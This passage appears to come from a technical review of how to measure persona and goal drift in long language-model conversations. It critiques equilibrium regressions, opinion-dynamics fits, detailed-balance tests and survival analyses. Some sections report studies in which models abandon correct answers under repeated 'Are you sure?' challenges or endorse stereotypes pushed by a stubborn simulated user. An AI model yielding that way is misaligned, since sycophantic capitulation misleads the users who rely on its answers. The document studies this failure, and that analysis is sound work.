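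Long conversations are also rare, but they count for more when we measure shares of time instead of shares of conversations. Microsoft found that only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. If the average conversation had six messages, that 1% would contain at least 8% of all messages. A persona that appeared only in long conversations would take up a larger share of the chatbot's output than of its conversations.

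Even an operator with every transcript could mistake a change in users for drift. Let $n_u$ be the share of conversations started by users of type $u$, $s_u$ the probability that such a user continues after each turn, and $b_u$ the share of replies to them that express persona B. Among the conversations still going at turn $t$, B's share is

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_u n_u\, s_u^{\,t-1}\, b_u}{\sum_u n_u\, s_u^{\,t-1}}$$

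Suppose 90% of users ask practical questions, continue with probability 0.70, and see B in 1% of replies. The other 10% want company, continue with probability 0.95, and see B in 20% of replies.

| Turn | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies in B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 19% | 20% |

The probability of B never changes within any conversation, but the practical users leave sooner, which makes this look like drift that levels off. Comparing early and late turns of the same conversations would remove this error.

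The comparison could still mislead if the persona itself affects which users stay. Users who dislike a rude persona may leave, which makes the late turns look better, while users who enjoy flattery may stay, which makes a flattering persona look more common. An operator could separate the effect of the conversation history from the effect of the kind of user by clearing the context in a random half of long conversations and comparing the next replies.

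Operators also shorten bad episodes by intervening. In the slower two-state chain, a stay in B lasts 1,000 turns on average. If an operator watching for B stops a run with probability 0.05 at each turn spent there and replaces it with a new run in A, the average stay falls to about 20 turns. B would then account for about 0.4% of logged turns instead of 17%, and only about 2% of visits to B would end with the run returning to A on its own. A reader of the logs who ignored the interventions would conclude that B was very rare and almost impossible to leave.

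## Stochastic models fitted to drift data

Several research groups have fitted stochastic models to conversations between or with language models. None of the fits yet shows that personas or goals settle into a stable long-run mixture. The most direct claim of an equilibrium rests on a regression that gives much the same result when every turn is independent noise. Studies of opinions in group discussions have better controls, but the best-fitting model changes with the topic. The clearest evidence that the starting state stops affecting later output comes from agents that write words under an arithmetic rule and remember only the last word.

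### An equilibrium from eight turns

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They measure it as the difference between a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, when both continue the same conversation. Let $q_t(y)$ be the probability that the test model gives to the next token $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ the reference model's probability. Then

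$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the test model is likely to produce text that the reference model would almost never produce.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model kept rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. From turn 2, each message also asked for something that conflicted with these rules, such as a personal anecdote. The runs lasted eight turns, and some included reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6. In the other task, models played customers of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents. Reminders of the customer's goal came at turns 4 and 7. One simulated customer gave a date of birth despite instructions not to.

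Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the reduction produced by a reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they regressed the change in divergence on the current divergence:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \hat{D}^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

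They interpret a negative slope $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has drifted too far. The table gives their fits for the rewriting task and adds the persistence, $1+b$, the fraction of any gap from the equilibrium that should remain one turn later.

| Model | Reminders | $a$ | $b$ | Persistence | Equilibrium | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.74 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
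| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.74 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 15.51 | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.82 | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.20 | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 42.93 | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

### Why noise gives the same slope

Suppose we roll a die repeatedly and regress the change from each roll to the next on the current roll. After a six the next roll can't be higher, and after a one it can't be lower. The fitted slope is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5, even though no roll affects the next.

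The same happens with any independent noise around a fixed mean. If $D_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, the change is $\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t$, which contains the current noise with a minus sign. Regressing the change on $D_t$ gives a slope of −1, a correlation of $-1/\sqrt{2}$ (about −0.71), an $R^2$ of 0.5, and $-a/b$ equal to $\mu$. Three of the six fits have slopes within 0.05 of −1, and two of those three have an $R^2$ of 0.49.

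Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) gives the figure of $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and attributes it to mathematical coupling, which arises because the starting value appears on both sides of the comparison. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs had found the largest falls in patients with the highest initial pressure. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent for these patients, but the pattern disappeared with better statistical methods.

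Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that regressing the change instead of the later value lowers the slope by exactly 1 and alters nothing else of substance. So a slope of −1 in the table means that the current divergence doesn't predict the next one at all. Their formula for the correlation also shows that the $R^2$ values add little. If the divergence varies equally at earlier and later turns, then

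$$R^2 = -\frac{b}{2}$$

Four of the six fits match this to within about 0.03, so their $R^2$ mostly restates the slope.

A persistence near zero also fits badly with the idea that drift is being restrained. In the recurrence, divergence carries over from one turn to the next, and $g$ pulls it back. If the persistence is zero, $g$ cancels the whole gap within one turn, which we can't distinguish from a process in which nothing carries over. Each turn of the rewriting task also brought a different conflicting request, so the requests probably caused some of the variation in divergence.

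GPT-4.1 provides an accidental check on the method because it was both a test model and the reference. Its divergence from itself should be about zero at every turn, and Dongre and colleagues report that it stayed below 0.05 over ten turns. Yet the regression gives it an equilibrium of 1.8 without reminders, with a residual standard deviation of 2.7, and almost the same slope as Llama 3.1 70B. Since the method finds a restoring force even in a model's drift from itself, it is probably picking up measurement noise.

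Noise can also hide a process with no pull at all. Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction due to Blomqvist. If $k$ is the share of the variance that comes from measurement error, then

$$b_{\text{true}} = \frac{b_{\text{observed}} + k}{1 - k}$$

An observed slope of −0.5 would correspond to a true slope of zero if half the variance were measurement error. Dongre and colleagues don't report $k$, which they could have estimated by measuring the same turn several times.

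The fits also rest on very little data, because eight turns contain only seven changes. Dongre and colleagues' rank correlations between divergence and change are all multiples of 1/28, as seven data points would produce, so each fit apparently used a single series of seven changes. If so, the published $R^2$ values imply that the ordinary 95% confidence intervals for four of the six slopes include zero. They report that the slope stayed negative when they resampled whole conversations, but it would also stay negative if the data were independent noise. They describe the rank correlations as below −0.7, although two of the six are −0.32 and −0.54.

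In such short series, even the sign of the slope means little. A random walk has independent steps and no limit on how far it wanders, yet its fitted slope tends to be negative, because a walk that ends high usually has low values early on. Dividing the slope's expected numerator by its expected denominator gives $-3/(n+1)$ for $n$ changes, or about −0.4 for seven.

Dongre and colleagues also plot the running average of the divergence, which flattens for every model. A running average nearly always flattens, because a new turn gets less weight as the number of turns grows. At turn 8, the new reading moves the average by only an eighth of the difference between that reading and the previous average.

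Divergence shows no obvious growth over the runs' eight to ten turns. This is evidence against rapid, runaway drift, but slower growth would be hard to see. For Llama 3.1 70B, the noise is about four units per turn, so eight turns are too few to reliably detect a rise of one unit per turn, even though that rise would double the model's divergence in about 15 turns.

A flat divergence could also hide drift that the two models share. Both read the same history, so the test model's earlier informal replies may make GPT-4.1 more informal too. A constant gap may just reflect a difference in style that existed from the start. The measure gives only the distance from GPT-4.1's behaviour, so two quite different personas can have the same score.

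### Reminders and a negative distance

Dongre and colleagues say that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The residuals have a standard deviation of four to five units, so this rise is not evidence that reminders do harm.

The equilibrium estimate for Llama 3.1 8B falls from 20.4 to 17.6, but the 17.6 comes from a fit with a persistence of −1.44. In that fit, any gap from the equilibrium changes sign and grows by 44% each turn, so the process moves away from 17.6 even though the formula $-a/b$ gives that value. A rollout that starts one unit above 17.6 would be about 27 units below it nine turns later, at a negative divergence, which is impossible.

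The customer simulations provide better evidence that reminders help, because the researchers simply compared averages. Reminders reduced the mean divergence by 6–12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal rose by 16–27%. This agrees with the persona experiments, where reminders slowed drift but did not stop it.

The theory has a separate error. Dongre and colleagues give the following bound, where $\lambda$ is a persistence between 0 and 1, $\epsilon$ is the largest possible noise and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders:

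$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda}$$

If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative. After enough turns the whole right-hand side is negative as well, and a distance can't be less than a negative number. The mistake is to treat reminders as narrowing the distance from the old equilibrium, when they move the equilibrium itself. With a constant reminder $\delta$ at every turn, the recurrence gives a new level of

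$$D^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}$$

and noise keeps the divergence within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of this level in the long run. If $\lambda$ is near zero, as most of the fits suggest, a reminder affects only the turn at which it appears. Two reminders in eight turns would then lower the average by a quarter of one reminder's effect.

### The same ratio with more data

The ratio $-a/b$ is a reasonable estimator if the data follow the model. In the faster two-state chain from earlier, with persona A recorded as 0 and persona B as 1, the expected change is 0.02 from A and −0.10 from B. The regression therefore has an intercept of 0.02 and a slope of −0.12, and the ratio is one-sixth, which is B's long-run share. But the regression can't test whether a long-run share exists, because it assumes fixed switching probabilities. For the slower chain, the ratio is 0.0002/0.0012, also one-sixth, but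 the estimate from a run with few switches could fall almost anywhere.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used the same ratio and checked it on new runs. Three copies of a model had to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities. The researchers suppose that each agent has a hidden anchor $c_i$, a belief that keeps pulling its answer $x_i$:

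$$x_i(t+1) - x_i(t) = \alpha\,\big(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\,\big(c_i - x_i(t)\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the neighbour's answer. The regression's intercept is $\beta_i c_i$, so dividing it by $\beta_i$ gives the anchor.

If agents only average their opinions, no agent can become more confident than the most confident one was at the start. In 77% of Llama 3.1 70B's runs, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above that limit, which was a good reason to look for an anchor.

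For each case, Pokharel and Dantu fitted the model to two runs and predicted the changes in a third. For Llama 3.1 70B, $R^2$ fell from 0.86 on the fitted data to 0.44 on new runs. For Qwen3 32B it fell from 0.64 to 0.08, and for gpt-oss-20b from 0.61 to −0.94, which is much worse than always predicting the average change. Within single runs, the confidence interval for the strength of an agent's pull included zero in 46–87% of cases, depending on the language model. They call the anchor "weakly identified" and attribute the wide intervals to having only five changes per run. *Drift No More?* reports $R^2$ values from data of about the same length, without a test on new runs.

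### Opinions in group discussions

Sociologists have long used simple equations to model how people in a group influence one another. The models differ in whether initial opinions have a lasting effect. In the DeGroot model, each person moves towards the average of the others, and a connected group eventually agrees on an average of its members' initial opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person also keeps returning to their own initial opinion, so the effect of initial opinions is permanent. In an attractor model, everyone moves towards a fixed point, and the effect of their initial opinions disappears.

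A weak pull towards the initial opinion can have a large lasting effect. Suppose that at each step an agent's new opinion is 10% its initial opinion, 81% its current opinion and 9% a fixed group average. Its opinion eventually settles slightly closer to where it began than to the group average.

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) compared stochastic models of drift in six recent language models. In each run, ten copies of one language model discussed government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each copy had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. Their initial opinions were evenly spaced from −0.8 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

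Every round, each agent wrote a statement that all the others read, then rated six claims about subsidies from 1 to 7. Three claims favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything scored zero. The scoring doesn't depend on any theory of how opinions change, and the researchers fitted the theories afterwards. They confirmed that their procedure recovers the right model from artificial data.

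To choose between models, they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. In its usual form for a least-squares fit,

$$\text{BIC} = n\,\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\,\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $k$ the number of fitted parameters and RSS the sum of squared errors. The lowest value wins, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to justify itself. If two models start out equally plausible, a margin of $m$ corresponds to odds of very roughly $e^{m/2}$ for the better one.

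The table gives the final standard deviation of the ten opinions, which started at 0.47. It also gives the best-fitting model, its BIC margin over the runner-up, and the best model for a second topic, the four-day working week.

| Language model | Spread with discussion | Spread without | Best model | Margin | Best model, second topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Polarising | 3.7 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
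| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | Friedkin–Johnsen | 3.0 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | Attractor | 5.9 | Polarising |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Friedkin–Johnsen | 18.5 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | Friedkin–Johnsen | 13.6 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Unresolved | 0.7 | Friedkin–Johnsen |

In the runs without discussion, agents answered the same questionnaire for 20 rounds without writing or reading any statements, but their opinions still changed. The opinions of Claude Opus 5's agents converged as much as they did with discussion, while those of GPT-4.1's agents diverged. Someone who looked only at the discussion runs would have concluded that Opus 5's agents persuaded one another. Because the control removes both writing and reading, it doesn't show which of the two matters for the other models.

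Discussion had a much clearer effect on agents with committed personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity. Without discussion, all agents from the five language models tested stayed on their assigned side for 20 rounds. With discussion, 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents stayed on their side, compared with 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 97% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Another 20% of Opus 5's agents crossed to the other side, and the remaining 20% presumably ended exactly in the middle.

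The results don't settle whether early turns have a lasting effect. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which initial opinions have a permanent influence, was clearly the best model for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But each agent's persona stayed in its prompt throughout, which could produce the same result even if the early turns had no lasting effect.

For other language models, the choice of fitted model is fragile. GPT-4.1's margin of 3.0 corresponds to odds between four and five to one. When the researchers doubled both the number of agents and the number of rounds, the attractor model fitted best in three of GPT-4.1's five runs and Friedkin–Johnsen in two. These two models have opposite implications for the role of the starting point, and a modest change in design was enough to switch between them. The ranking of the language models by final spread was much more stable across the two topics,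 with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran each fitted model forward for the whole discussion, starting from only the initial opinions. This is harder than predicting one round at a time and more relevant to long-run drift. For Claude Opus 5, the typical error was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a forecast that no opinions would change. For Claude Sonnet 5, the errors were 0.24 and 0.26, so the fitted model was hardly better than assuming no change.

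In other studies too, how well these equations fit varies by language model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* that the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models described dialogues between DeepSeek V3 agents well and those between Mistral Large agents worst. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites a simulation in which opinions changed more sharply than the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows.

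### Varying the starting opinions

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing whether the starting point matters. Two copies of a model discussed one of 12 statements for five rounds. Each copy began with a monologue supporting one of five opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the researchers covered all 25 combinations. They asked each copy for its opinion after every round and left the question out of its later context.

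For most of the six models tested, the two opinions quickly moved towards a common point, often after a single round. This point was usually close to the opinion the model gave when nobody had assigned it one. The exception was Grok 4.1 Fast, whose agents stayed about as far apart as they began.

Some of this convergence came from the questionnaire. Brockers and colleagues asked about each statement in both a positive and a negative form, and on some topics one model, DolphinMixtral, moved towards agreement with both. If they had used only the positive form, this movement would have looked like an attractor in the model's opinions. In other cases, the monologue failed to give an agent its intended extreme starting opinion, so the test covered a narrower range of starting opinions than planned.

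Brockers and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which several influences pull on an agent's opinion, including its partner's view and the language model's own default. Each pull weakens as the discussion goes on, by a factor of $e^{-t/\tau}$ after $t$ rounds, and for most models it became weak within a few rounds. This makes a large difference to the long run. If only the default pulls on the agent, with strength $\beta$ in the first round, the fraction of the initial gap that never closes is

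$$\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - \beta e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. A constant pull of that strength would leave 3% of the gap between the agent's opinion and its default after five rounds, and eventually none. If the pull fades with $\tau$ equal to one round, about 37% of the gap remains permanently. The opinions would level off in both cases, but in the second the agent stops before reaching its default. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the fitted pulls fade to zero or to some low constant level.

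### Detailed balance

A long-run mixture would be easier to measure if we could calculate it from how often a model moves between each pair of states. This works for processes that satisfy a condition called detailed balance. If $\pi(f)$ is the long-run share of state $f$ and $P(g \mid f)$ the probability of moving from $f$ to $g$, the condition is

$$\pi(f)\,P(g \mid f) = \pi(g)\,P(f \mid g)$$

for every pair of states. In the long run, moves from $f$ to $g$ are then exactly as common as moves from $g$ to $f$. Rearranging the condition gives the ratio of the two shares, so we could compare two personas without waiting for the whole process to settle.

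A process can have a long-run mixture without detailed balance. If a model always goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, it spends a third of its time in each, but it never moves from B to A.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested the condition with a word game. If A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, the letters of WIZARDS add up to 100. The model saw one such word and had to write another. The researchers collected 20,000 replies from each of three models and estimated each transition probability as

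$$P(g \mid f) \approx \frac{N(f \to g)}{N(f)}$$

where $N(f \to g)$ is the number of times the model answered $f$ with $g$, and $N(f)$ the number of attempts from $f$. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only five.

Under detailed balance, every state has a potential $V$, a kind of height, that determines all the ratios:

$$\ln\frac{P(g \mid f)}{P(f \mid g)} = V(f) - V(g)$$

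Low states are common in the long run, since $\pi(f)$ is proportional to $e^{-V(f)}$. Song and colleagues estimated the heights by minimising a total penalty, to which each observed move from $f$ to $g$ adds $e^{-(V(f)-V(g))/2}$. Uphill moves add more than downhill ones, so the fit assigns lower heights to states that the model tends to move towards. They then compared the observed log ratios with the fitted differences in height. A separate check needs no fitted heights, because the product of the probabilities around any closed loop of three states should be the same in both directions.

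The researchers also measured how much agreement the fitting procedure creates by itself, the check missing from the equilibrium regression in *Drift No More?*. They redirected the observed transitions to random words and refitted the heights. They also generated artificial data that satisfied detailed balance by construction. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between log ratios and height differences was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the randomised data and 0.90 for the balanced data. For a second agent, which proposed formulas to fit a set of measurements, the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.00 for the randomised data and 0.97 for the balanced data. For two agents whose states were strings of random integers, the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.43.

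This is good evidence for approximate balance among the pairs that Song and colleagues could test. The test required repeated moves in both directions, which left 329 word pairs for GPT-5 Nano, or about 7% of its distinct transitions. This requirement tends to exclude strongly one-way moves, which are the most likely to violate balance. Song and colleagues also found that pairs seen in only one direction were mostly compatible with the fitted heights, but one-way data can provide only a limit.

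Another experiment tested the effect of the starting word directly, using 100 chains of ten steps that began from different words, some of them meaningless strings like ZZXX. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached ATTITUDE in 89 of them, after 2.3 steps on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 99, after one step. Gemini then mostly alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. For GPT-5 Nano, 630 of the 645 words formed a single group in which the model could get from any word to any other, so the observed transitions imply a single long-run mixture of words.

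These agents forget their starting word so easily because the software shows them only the latest word. In a conversation, the model can still see the history, so the latest persona label may not be enough to predict the next one. Detailed balance can't hold at the level of tokens. In the earlier example with a three-token window, 011 can become 110, but 110 can become only 100 or 101, so that step can't be reversed.

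An experiment with two persona labels also could not test detailed balance, because switches between two states always balance in the long run. A test needs at least three personas and enough switches between each pair to compare both directions.

Song and colleagues also left out replies that repeated the word the model had just seen. This omission doesn't affect whether the moves balance, but a similar one would badly distort estimates of a persona mixture, because a persona's share depends on how long the model stays in it. If we ignored turns without a switch, the two-state chain that spends 83% of its time in A would appear to split its time equally between A and B.

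## Time until the first switch

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long an event takes to happen, can describe how soon a rollout first leaves its assigned persona or goal. Researchers have used it to study models under pressure to give up a correct answer and agents told to wait for a reward. In both cases the hazard, which is the chance of a first failure at a given turn if none has happened yet, often changed over the turns, whereas a simple two-state Markov chain implies a constant hazard. These studies count only the first failure and don't measure how long a model takes to recover, so they can't give the long-run mixture of personas or goals.

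### Hazard, survival and unfinished runs

Let $h(t)$ be the hazard of a switch from persona A to persona B at turn $t$. To get through $t$ turns without a switch, a run has to avoid one at every turn, so the probability of surviving that long is

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(u)\big)$$

Some runs end before any switch, because the user leaves or the researchers have set a limit. Statisticians call these runs censored. We don't know when a censored run would have switched, only that it hadn't done so by the time it ended. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer studies, uses each run for as long as someone observed it. If $n_j$ runs are still in A just before turn $t_j$, and $d_j$ of them switch at that turn, then

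$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

For example, three of six runs might switch, at turns 4, 9 and 15. In a fourth, the user leaves after turn 6, and the other two reach the 20-turn limit without switching.

| Turn | Runs still in A and observed | Switches | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 63% |
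| 15 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 42% |

The estimated chance of going 20 turns without a switch is 42%. Counting the run that ended at turn 6 as a success would give 50%, and leaving it out would give 40%.

Clark and colleagues stress that the method works only if censored cases are as likely to have the event later as those still under observation. Chatbot conversations may well violate this assumption, since users may leave just as a persona turns rude.

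### Giving up a correct answer

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to a benchmark from *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question and then faces up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event being timed is the first wrong answer after a correct start. The data cover 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The same statistical methods apply to changes of persona, although abandoning a correct answer isn't one.

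The researchers compared three kinds of statistical model. In a Cox model, each feature of the dialogue multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor. In an accelerated failure time model, each feature stretches or shrinks the time until failure. A random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The accelerated failure time models were best at ranking conversations by how soon they would fail. They ordered up to 87% of comparable pairs correctly, compared with 86–87% for the Cox models and 85% for the forest.

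The models differed much more in their Brier scores, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, which were about 0.18 for the accelerated models and 0.34 for the Cox models. But the scores for the final round are hard to believe. In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight rounds, so predicting a 63% chance of failure for every conversation would score 0.23. The Cox models scored about 0.45, worse than this constant guess, while one accelerated model scored 0.000, which would require perfect predictions. Perhaps the features contained information about the outcome, or the scoring treated conversations that survived as failures.

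The strongest predictor of failure was an abrupt change between one user message and the next, which Li and colleagues measured as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. In the Cox model for GPT-4o, such changes were associated with almost five times the hazard of failure. However, the challenges came from eight fixed templates, and the statistical models did not control for the template, so abrupt changes may simply have coincided with the more persuasive messages.

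They also report that cumulative drift, the sum of all changes so far, is protective. But a conversation that survives longer has more changes to add up, so a large total may be a result of survival and not a cause. They point out that the accelerated models agree with the Cox models here, but the accelerated models are especially open to this error because they summarise each conversation in a single set of figures. Elsewhere, they report the opposite pattern: they describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations.

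The 88 conversations that failed did so at round 5.7 on average. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would have been about 3.9. So the hazard must have risen over the eight rounds, either because the pressure built up or because the later challenges happened to be stronger.

### Agents told to wait

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 simulated minutes, an agent had to reply that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow, and eating ended the run.

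The agent's persona varied by age (child, adult, senior or none) and by appetite (craving, liking, neutral or none). Agents either waited alone or saw what others did, and they either had to use a tool for questioning their own decisions or could choose to. These combinations gave 64 conditions for each of eight models, with 84,540 runs in total. Agents ate the marshmallow in about one run in six.

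At any given minute, the odds of eating were 8.7 times as high for a child persona as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior as for an adult. With a neutral appetite, the odds were about a quarter of those with a craving. Seeing other agents made almost no difference, and compulsory self-questioning slightly raised the odds.

The hazard took three shapes:

| Hazard over the 20 minutes | Models |
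|---|---|
| Near-flat | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Early spike | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Two peaks, one early and one in the last few minutes | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small |

Bogdanov and colleagues place each of the other two models in two groups. Qwen3-235B is in the near-flat group in one part of the paper and the early-spike group in another. DeepSeek 3.1 is in both the early-spike group and a separate "context-sensitive" group.

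### What a flat or falling hazard means

A two-state chain has a flat hazard, so a run that has lasted 50 turns has the same expected time left before its first switch as a new run. A near-flat hazard is consistent with such a chain, but the evidence for GPT-4o mini is thin because only 15 of its roughly 10,000 runs are among the failures the researchers classified, fewer than one per minute of the test.

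The average hazard can fall over time even if every run has a constant hazard, so a falling average doesn't by itself show that runs become more stable. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary medical trial. Half the patients have a constant hazard of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, so the average starts at 0.3. The high-risk patients tend to die sooner, and by time 5 they make up only 12% of the survivors. The average hazard is then about 0.15 and still falling towards 0.1.

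Differences between runs probably explain part of the early spike in the waiting task, since the pooled data mix child personas with adult ones. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the spike shrank and the hazard became flatter.

Falling hazards also appear in newer models. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a stubborn user who argued for a false belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. A run collapsed, and ended, if the tested model endorsed the belief. Tang and colleagues emphasise that the share of runs that collapsed grew with length, but a cumulative share can never fall, so the hazard is more informative. This table, calculated from their results for 100 questions about stereotypes, gives the chance of collapse in each period among runs that had not collapsed before it.

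| Model | Turns 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 23% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2% |

The hazard fell steeply for three of the four models, even though the user only began to argue at turn 2. Some stereotypes may be easier to reject than others. If so, the questions that remain in later turns are mostly easy ones. Running each question many times would show whether the hazard also falls for a single question.

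Another possible cause is self-imitation. In the Pólya urn described earlier, the chance of drawing black falls from 10% to 5% after ten white draws in a row. But runs that don't imitate themselves can produce exactly the same distribution of times until the first black action. This happens if each run has its own fixed probability of a black action, and these probabilities are distributed like the shares at which the urn's runs settle. First-switch times alone therefore can't be used to distinguish self-imitation from fixed differences between runs, however many are collected. An experiment could distinguish them by giving one agent histories with different numbers of earlier refusals to eat and comparing what it does next.

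A similar debate concerns how agents fail at long tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposed a constant hazard, as in radioactive decay. Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, with a more flexible hazard:

$$h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}$$

The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls over time if $k$ is smaller. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed the constant hazard, accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If $k$ is 0.6, an agent that completes 50% of tasks of a given length should complete 35% of tasks twice as long, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

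Hamilton suggests that $k$ is below 1 because agents get better as they work through a task, but differences between tasks could have the same effect. Hamilton also warns that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder. METR's own curve fits about equally well. All of these figures measure time by how long a person would need for the task, so they can't be converted into a hazard per turn for personas.

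### What a rising hazard means

If each run has a constant hazard, differences between runs can't make the average hazard rise. The runs most likely to switch leave first, so the average among those that remain can only stay level or fall. The rise in the question-answering data and the late peak for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small therefore mean that the risk increases over time within at least some runs.

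The length of the history is one possible reason. In the waiting task, the agents knew which minute it was and that the test would end after 20 minutes, so they may also have been reacting to the clock. The reasons they gave for failing changed with time. Craving accounted for 43% of early failures but only 16% of late ones, while fatigue rose to 20%. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that the models were really tired and think it more likely that they had learned how people talk about waiting. Hiding the clock or varying the announced length of the wait would help to separate these explanations.

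### The missing return

Even a perfect estimate of the hazard of leaving A doesn't tell us how much time a model spends in B. Suppose a run keeps alternating between the two personas, with an average spell of $m_A$ turns in A and $m_B$ in B. A spell is an unbroken stay in one persona. Each full cycle takes $m_A + m_B$ turns on average, so

$$\text{long-run share of B} = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

With average spells of 50 turns in A and 10 in B, as in the faster two-state chain, B's share is 10/60, or about 17%. The same 50-turn spells in A are compatible with almost any other share:

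| Average spell in B | Long-run share of B |
|---|---|
| 1 turn | 2% |
| 10 turns | 17% |
| 50 turns | 50% |
| 500 turns | 91% |
| Never returns | 100% |

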